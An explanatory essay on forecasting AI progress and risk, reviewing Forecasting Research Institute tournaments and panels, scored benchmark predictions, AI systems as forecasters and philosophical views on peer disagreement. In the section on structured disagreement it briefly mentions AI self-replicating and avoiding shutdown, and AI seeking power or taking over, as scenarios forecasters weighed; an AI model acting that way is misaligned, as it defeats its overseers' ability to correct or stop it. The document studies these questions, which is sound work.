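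Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a method for finding near-term questions that would inform people's views of long-term risk, using advanced AI as its case study. The method, published in 2024, is called conditional trees because each near-term event opens branches on which people can place further events. The Institute interviewed people, surveyed them on combinations of questions, and used a measure of the value of information to compare how much different questions would tell people. The method addresses a weakness of forecasting contests, whose organizers tend to choose questions that are easy to resolve. For example, a question about next year's benchmark record may resolve clearly without changing anyone's view of the long-term risk.

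Even well-chosen questions may resolve only a few percent of the uncertainty, as in the example. The questions from the Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk were expected to resolve similarly little.

Conditional answers are also easy to misread as advice. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates. Governments are more likely to impose them when many people are dying, so a forecaster can expect more deaths with a mandate than without one and still think that mandates save lives. The same can happen with AI. Suppose there is a 30% chance that advanced AI will prove hard to control, and that governments would halt its development with a probability of 60% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Suppose also that a halt would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 20% if AI is hard to control, and from 2% to 1% if it isn't. The overall risk would still be about 15% with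 a halt and 6% without one, because governments are more likely to halt development when AI is hard to control.

Someone looking for warning signs wants those two numbers. But someone deciding whether to support a halt needs to compare the risk with a halt in every case to the risk with a halt in none, which in this example are 6.7% and 10.4%. Karger and colleagues make the second comparison by asking forecasters to assume that a government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else as it is now. Since only one of the two futures can happen, the organizer can never score the difference against an outcome and must again rely on reciprocal scoring or something like it.

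An organizer can score the near-term part of a conditional forecast in the ordinary way. In the example, the 20% for a $10 billion disaster will resolve by the end of 2030. The 15% and the 5% will not, but the organizer can ask the forecaster for the risk again once the disaster has happened or the deadline has passed. If someone who said that a disaster would take them to 15% reports 7% after one occurs, and nothing else important has happened, then at least one of the two answers misstated how much the disaster affected their estimate.

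## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Some recent forecasting questions about AI have now resolved, so researchers can score the answers. Most concern quantities a few years after the forecast, such as benchmark scores and company revenue. Forecasters usually underestimated how well AI would do on tests, and superforecasters and the public were often less accurate than specialists. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on the wider economy by now.

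### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, some resolving within two years and others not until 2100. The Institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, because it wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another.

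The experts were much more worried than the superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may come from a general outlook on danger rather than views about AI.

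Months of debate changed few minds, even among the most active participants. In comments on the announcement, some of them blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, often waited more than a week for feedback, and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such complex subjects. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The format can't be the whole explanation, because skeptics and worried participants also still disagreed widely after the Institute's later eight-week collaboration on AI risk.

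The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement work on existential risk.

### The first 38 results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by 2025, four of which were about what AI could do. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

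| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress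 than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate across all the tournament's resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public were far less accurate, scoring at about the third percentile of tournament participants.

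Individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were easy for the formulas because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but none that it beat the trend formula.

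### How far four results favor the experts

The four AI results can serve as evidence about whose view of AI progress to trust. For each result, the likelihood ratio is the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

An observer who initially trusted both groups equally would then be 98% sure that the experts had the better view. But the same assumption of independence implies that the experts gave all four results together a chance of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters 1 in 32,000. By this measure, both groups did very badly. Someone who had given each result a 60% chance would have given all four together a chance about 65 times higher than the experts did.

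A better explanation is that the results share a cause. Language models improved faster than either group expected, which raised all four scores. In the extreme case, AI could win gold at the Olympiad only if it had also reached the other three scores. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the gold medal, and the ratio would be 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7.

A rough middle case assumes that the four results are normally distributed, that each has to pass a threshold, and that every pair has a correlation of 0.8. Zhu found a close to identical average correlation between benchmarks, though the correlation between models' scores is only a stand-in for the correlation between forecasters' errors.

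| Assumption | Experts' chance of all four | Superforecasters' chance of all four | Ratio | Trust in the experts, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent results | 0.2% | 0.003% | 65 | 98% |
| Correlation of 0.8 | 6.6% | 1.5% | 4.4 | 82% |
| Gold only with the other three | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 | 79% |

A ratio of about 4 is useful evidence about AI progress but weak evidence that the experts have better judgment in general, because someone who always expects technology to advance quickly would have been right about AI but wrong about hydrogen.

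### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Institute asks its expert panel five or six questions about once a month. The panel began in June 2025 and is due to run through 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. About 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters also take part. On most numerical questions, panelists give a median and their 25th and 75th percentiles. They also explain their reasoning, and the Institute pays prizes for accuracy.

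People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded, while staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who responded. The Institute weighted the answers to correct for this, and the results barely changed.

Several of the panel's forecasts about AI's abilities have already proved too low. One concerned FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days each. The median expert expected AI to solve 75% of them by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The 23% of experts who had expected at least 90% by 2030 came closer.

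In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the top score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. The miss is less dramatic than it looks because the test set had only 15 problems. One reader worked out that GPT-5.2 had solved five, while four earlier models had solved three between them.

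The panel also forecast time horizons at an 80% success rate, as METR measures them. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* gives these medians:

| | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year AI reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

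On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth that experts expected by December had happened in under three weeks.

The experts' two forecasts are also hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 takes 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.2 doublings, and a date of 2030 allows at least three years for them, or at least 29 months each. The median expert roughly continued the trend through 2026 and then, in effect, assumed that progress would become four times slower. Some panelists may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, and the medians for the two dates may come from different people, but forecasters who find a break like this in their own answers should be able to explain it.

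### Which trend to extend

Extending a trend would have beaten the panel on FrontierMath, but it requires choosing where the trend starts. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so it helps to convert a score s into log-odds before drawing a straight line:

L = ln[s / (1 − s)]

At the end of 2024, the best FrontierMath score was 2% (log-odds L = −3.89) until OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% (L = −1.15). According to Epoch AI, the best score a year later was 40.7% (L = −0.38). Extending a straight line in L from 2% through 40.7% predicts a score of 91% after another nine months, while starting the line at 24% predicts 55%. The actual score was 94%.

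The two starting points were only weeks apart but lead to very different forecasts. Even the lower line passes 75% in late 2027, about three years before the panel's date. Panelists answering in mid-2025 did not have the score from the end of that year, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, describes making this kind of mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on such a curve is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. He forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. These forecasts were higher than most people's, but the one for 2026 was still far too low.

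### How little the panel's beliefs moved

The Institute asked about AI's effect on society by 2040 in its first survey, in the summer of 2025, and again in its eighth, in April and May 2026. Panelists spread their probabilities over a scale devised by Nate Silver. On this scale, credit cards are a technology of the decade (level 7), electricity is a technology of the century (level 8) and agriculture is a technology of the millennium (level 9). The average expected level changed as follows:

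| | First survey | Eighth survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the people who answered both times, 74% ended within one level of where they started, 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between the two groups.

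Such small changes don't prove that the panel ignored the evidence. Someone who already expected AI to matter as much as electricity by 2040 might reasonably learn little from an AI's high score in mathematics. Augenblick and Rabin's work also implies that two answers to one question are too few to diagnose under-reaction. Some panelists lowered their answers, which is harder to explain because AI had exceeded several of the panel's forecasts in the meantime. Some of them may have read the scale differently the second time.

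In the eighth survey, the Institute also asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 and, if they did, a median date of 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%, which is 80% of 50%. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047.

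### The mathematics problem expected in 2054

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem of this kind. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

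The probability that the researchers gave to an early solution matters more than the 28-year error. If the chance of a solution was the same each year and added up to 50% over 30 years, the solution had about a 4% chance, or 1 in 25, of arriving within 21 months, as it did.

Others were nearly as surprised. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. The median expert on the Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. The median forecast works out to about 6% a year if the chance is the same in each of 15 years. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict early success. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy."

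These forecasts all concern one event, so they count as one surprise, and their probabilities should not be multiplied together. But the hundreds of other solutions make it unlikely that AI just happened to find one problem that suited it. The researchers misjudged AI's general ability in mathematics.

### Forecasters who came closer

Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is too broad. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict several measures of AI progress for the end of that year, and 421 did. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

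| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecaster was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The forecasters were an unusual group whom AI Digest had found mostly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. They were predicting only a year ahead, and many answered after OpenAI had announced o3's results, which had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24%.

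The same group was less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Its median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave forecasters an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even with a correct one, most people would have forecast about $19 billion at most. The group also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. It gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse to "high," which OpenAI did.

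An earlier set of forecasts shows a similar difference between benchmarks and other measures. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Across all the questions, their forecasts were not biased in either direction. The errors on revenue are more recent, and they count against the view that AI improves quickly only on tests.

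In Todd's comparison, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a deliberately aggressive scenario, projected $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd chose which forecasts to compare, so his list is not a representative sample. He does include one of his own forecasts that may prove too high, $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of 2026.

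### Predictions that came too early

Leaders of AI companies have made the opposite error. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce during 2025, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three predictions as missed. Of its five settled predictions, only the Olympiad gold medal came true. The site collects the most attention-grabbing claims it can find, so its results are weak evidence of how often company leaders are right.

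Todd judges the company leaders less harshly. His rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Both assessments can be right, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss but is only a small error for someone preparing for the change. For that purpose, the leaders' forecasts were much better than those of the researchers who said 2054.

Some of the boldest predictions, made by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, have not yet been resolved. *Introducing LEAP*, the launch announcement for a panel of expert forecasters, quotes him as saying in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. In May 2025, he said that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. The median expert on the panel expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, which is less than the 6.8% implied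 by the trend but far from a collapse.

So far the panel's view has held up better. Most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026, and Todd accepts that there have been none. This was an easy forecast, because always predicting no change would also have been right. The result is also weak evidence for long timelines over short ones, since someone who expects AGI in 2029 need not expect mass unemployment in 2026.

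### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares them with superforecasters on questions about economic data, politics and other current events. In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This too came earlier than most people expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that superforecasters had expected AI to beat their benchmark score by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033.

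Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers. It also points out that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model had been shown, so AI systems may partly be copying human judgment. The Institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 scores becomes less reliable over time.

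A live contest avoids relying on old human scores. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus. The professionals' lead was 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the spring of 2025 and far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. A year before *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He had changed his mind by August 2026, when AI held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, though by then he was also working with an AI forecasting company.

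AI forecasters appear to make the same mistakes as people on questions about AI. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. One miss at 5% proves little, and some experts deny that forecasting AI poses any special problem. Still, AI systems that rely on the same articles, base rates and market prices as people are likely to share their errors. Agreement between human and AI forecasters about AI progress is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts.

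AI systems were also significantly worse at conditional questions when the Institute tested them in about 2025. The people Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters. This is a serious limitation for AI policy, because governments need to know how acting would change the risk.

### What the misses imply for timelines

A forecaster whose benchmark predictions prove too low has to decide what else to change. Take someone who, in mid-2025, expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath after five years and to reach AGI after 25, much as the median expert did. AI passes 75% after about one year. The forecaster could draw any of these conclusions:

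| Conclusion | New date for AGI |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath was a poor measure of progress towards AGI | 2050 |
| One step took four years less than expected, and the rest will take as long as before | 2046 |
| Every step will take a fifth of the time expected | 2030 |

The benchmark result does not show which of these is right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. Their similar accuracy gives no reason to prefer the earlier dates, although the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that accurate forecasts from a group with a median of 2030 would naively suggest that AI is on course for that date.

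Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. According to Epoch AI, he and Lifland disagree less about future benchmark scores than about what those scores mean. If two people expect the same scores, seeing those scores cannot bring their timelines closer together. Even when progress is fast, someone who expected it to be faster may move their predicted date later, as Greenblatt did in 2025.

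Revenue is better evidence on this point, because customers pay for work they find useful. The three companies' annualized revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, which makes it hard to believe that AI was improving only on tests. The last conclusion in the table requires progress on messy, long-running work to have sped up as much as progress on well-specified problems, but the internal OpenAI and Google data that Naam collected suggest that it hasn't. The misses therefore justify earlier dates than the panel's, but how much earlier depends mainly on how much of the remaining work resembles the tests.

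### What they imply for risk

Accuracy on short-term questions has so far been almost no help in deciding whose estimates of catastrophe to trust. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk, every correlation was close to zero.

This does not show that skill is irrelevant to judging risk, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Measurement error shrinks a correlation:

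Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy score)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill rather than luck. If reliability were 25% and the true correlation between skill and risk estimates were 0.3, researchers would expect to observe a correlation of 0.15. With 169 people, chance alone can produce a correlation that large in either direction. The result is evidence against a strong link between accuracy and either fear of AI or lack of fear, but a modest link is still possible.

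Faster progress has a limited effect on estimates of the risk by 2100, because most forecasters already expect AGI before then. Write the risk as:

Risk by 2100 = chance of AGI by 2100 × chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives

The superforecasters on the Institute's panel put the first factor at about 80%. Raising it to 100% would increase the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI by only a quarter, to about 0.48%. They would have to raise their estimate of the second factor to reach the specialists' 3%. Faster progress could be a reason to do so, since it leaves less time to make AI safe, but no benchmark in the tournament measured that danger.

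The second factor also depends on what governments, companies and the public do, which forecasters who do well on technology have predicted less accurately. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. The essay's technical predictions, such as chatbots developing into agents and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024, mostly came true, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions did not.

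The next large group of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. A yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favor the superforecasters by only 99/91, or about 1.1 to 1. Either answer would depend on Bostrom's idea of what counts as AGI.

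## How much weight to give people who disagree

Accuracy on short-term questions has not shown whose estimates of AI risk to trust, so readers of those estimates must decide how far to move towards people they disagree with. Philosophers study a simplified version of this problem, in which two "epistemic peers", people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it, reach different conclusions.

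### The equal-weight view

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) argues that a person should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as their own. Suppose you and a friend watch a close horse race. You think Horse A won and your friend thinks Horse B did. If you thought before the race that each of you was equally likely to be right in a disagreement, Elga says you should now be 50% confident that Horse A won.

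Any higher figure leads to an absurd result. If you could reasonably be 70% confident each time that you were right, after twenty disagreements you would be about 95% sure of having been right more often than your friend. You would have convinced yourself that you were the better judge without learning the result of a single race.

An example from the philosopher David Christensen, who also thinks people should revise their beliefs substantially when peers disagree, seems to count against this view. Two friends divide a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. The first can surely be more than 50% confident of being right. Elga agrees, because the weight a peer's opinion deserves depends on the circumstances. Before doing the sum, the first friend would have expected that an answer they found absurd was probably wrong. The full rule is that you should be as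 confident that you are right as you would have been, before thinking about the question, that you would be right in a disagreement of this kind.

Christensen (2009), in *Disagreement as evidence*, identifies a principle that divides philosophers on this issue. It requires people to judge the other side's reliability without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed question. Under this principle, someone worried about AI couldn't dismiss a skeptic as a poor judge merely because the skeptic's estimate seems too low, since they disagree about what the estimate should be.

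The philosopher Brian Weatherson begins his case against the equal-weight view by pointing out that it is itself a disputed philosophical position, so people who follow it should lose confidence in it when they meet able philosophers who reject it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that a rule of compromising in every disagreement can produce incoherent advice, and makes an exception for disagreements about how to respond to disagreement. This exception is less arbitrary than it looks, because any rule for forming beliefs has to avoid requiring people to abandon it.

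### When the original evidence still counts

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that giving peers' opinions equal weight makes the evidence irrelevant as soon as people compare opinions. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%. You read it correctly and say 20%, while I misread it and say 80%. Under equal weight, we should both move to 50%, so you have to move as far as I do. If the evidence supports 30% and two careless peers say 70% and 90%, they should both move to 80%, and that credence would count as reasonable under equal weight.

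Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, counts both the original evidence and the opinions. In the first case, we should both end up somewhere between 20% and 50%. Even mistaken opinions matter on this view. Kelly imagines a mathematician who has found a correct proof and shows it separately to several respected colleagues, all of whom call it unsound. The mathematician should become less certain, because someone can reason well and still have grounds to doubt their reasoning.

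This view is hard to follow in practice. The person who misread the evidence also believes it supports them, so both people will think the other should move more. Kelly accepts that good and bad reasoning can feel the same from the inside, but denies that this makes them equally justified. He may be right, but that doesn't help either person find out which of them reasoned well.

Kelly's and Elga's views give similar advice about AI risk. Kelly holds that peers' opinions count for more when there are more peers and the original evidence is thinner. The direct evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 is thin, and many capable people have judged it, so a follower of Kelly should give their opinions nearly as much weight as Elga would. The choice between the two views matters less than whom each side accepts as a peer.

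### Who counts as a peer

Philosophers usually define peers as people with the same evidence and equal ability. King argues in *Disagreement* (alternatively titled "A Good Peer is Hard to Find") that real opponents rarely meet that standard. Elga instead defines your peer as someone you would expect to be right as often as you in cases where you disagree.

Elga's test excludes many intelligent opponents. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these. Because of those disagreements, Ann expects Beth to be wrong about abortion even when she sets aside her own reasoning about it. If she also sets aside her views on all the connected questions, too little of her outlook remains to assess Beth's judgment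 in ethics, so the equal-weight view doesn't settle how much weight she should give Beth's opinion.

Disputes about AI risk are connected in the same way, because a person's estimate depends on how fast they think AI will improve, how much they trust long theoretical arguments and how well they expect governments to react. Two people who disagree about all of these can each decide that the other is not a peer. Elga denies that this lets people ignore their opponents. They should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and the view requires much more deference than most people show. But in practice it means deferring most to people who already agree with you on related questions, which is a poor way to discover errors that the whole group shares.

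Two sides can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on signs of good judgment that don't depend on the answer, such as a track record on resolved questions, hours spent on the subject, or the ability to state the other side's case accurately. These signs help exclude people who haven't done the work, but they have not been enough to choose between experienced forecasters and AI specialists.

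### Modesty and trusting one's own reasoning

Gregory Lewis's 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* argues that people should treat their own view as one among many, giving it no extra weight because it is theirs, and on most questions should believe roughly what the best-placed experts believe. Lewis recommends that people distinguish the credence their own reasoning supports from the one they hold after taking everyone else's views into account.

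A group loses information if everybody reports only the estimate they reach after taking other people's views into account. Suppose three people's own reasoning gives 70%, 10% and 10%, for an average of 30%. The first person announces 70%. The second averages that with their own 10% and announces 40%. The third averages both announcements with their own 10% and also announces 40%. The three announcements average 50%, because the first person's view has been counted several times. People can avoid this by sharing the estimate from their own reasoning and acting on the adjusted one.

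Choosing which experts to defer to is a harder problem for modesty. A person who deferred to AI researchers in December 2024 would have expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054, while someone who deferred to the heads of AI companies would have expected AI to write 90% of code by the end of 2025. Choosing between these groups takes some judgment about AI, which modesty was supposed to make unnecessary.

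Yudkowsky argued against modesty in the 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He thinks experts can be predictably wrong when nobody rewards them for being right, and that an outsider can sometimes tell. His best-known example is Japan's central bank. He had sided with economists who thought its policy was too tight, and he took the growth that followed a policy change as a sign that they were right. He also rejects the argument that because deluded people feel confident, nobody should trust their own confidence. He argues that people who are awake can know it, even though dreamers may not know they are dreaming.

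Cranks say the same about themselves, and a few remembered successes can't distinguish them from people who do reason better than the experts. To justify trusting their own reasoning over the experts', people would need a list of every time they rejected expert opinion, written down before the answer was known. Yudkowsky's record on AI is mixed. His forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad was closer than Christiano's, but he also expected a change of method that had not happened by early 2026. The AI researchers' error on mathematics supports his claim that expert consensus can be poor, but an outsider can't use it to work out which way the next consensus is wrong.

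### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

After the 2022 tournament changed few minds, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller and more intensive project. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were skeptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, whom staff at Open Philanthropy and people in the effective altruism movement had recommended.

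For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and by video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main task was to find cruxes, the questions whose answers would most change their estimates of existential catastrophe. Most of these questions would resolve by 2030. In the study, existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left a billion people alive and prosperous would not count.

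| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that exceeds humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

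The gap narrowed by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, but by only 8% when measured in log odds. Little of this change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that people disagreed because they hadn't listened, since members of each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points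 to 21.5. A much better question may not exist. If one near-term event could settle most of the dispute, people who disagreed this strongly would probably already disagree about whether that event will happen.

Different evidence would also change each group's mind. Skeptics would respond most to lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group would respond most to evidence about whether researchers could make AI do what people intend. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress would do little to change either group's views. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. The researchers thought this was mainly because a change of mind by someone you trust suggests there has been surprising news. Following trusted peers also means that members of a group will tend to change their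 views together, whether or not the news justifies it.

The deeper differences were about how the world works. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so they considered rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent species to be just as dangerous to us. They also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while skeptics doubted such arguments were much use for forecasting.

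Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and their estimates of severe harm over a thousand years were close. The thousand-year forecast covered a halving of the population and very low human well-being as well as extinction, so some of the agreement comes from the broader question. But most of the dispute about 2100 seems to be about how quickly capable AI would gain power, whether it would have harmful goals and whether anyone would stop it. Elga's rule gives little help here, because the participants disagreed about the same questions they would use to decide whose judgment to trust.

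### Combining 20% and 0.12%

Someone outside both groups may want a single number, and the number depends heavily on how they combine the two. The simplest method is the arithmetic mean:

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 ≈ 10%

Another is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 0.25 for the concerned group and 0.0012 for the skeptics, so:

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173, which is a probability of about 1.7%

If one of the groups has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean is the correct way to combine their estimates, by the ordinary rule for averaging over possibilities. The mean also keeps probabilities consistent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports averages instead of medians for its three scenarios of AI progress so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

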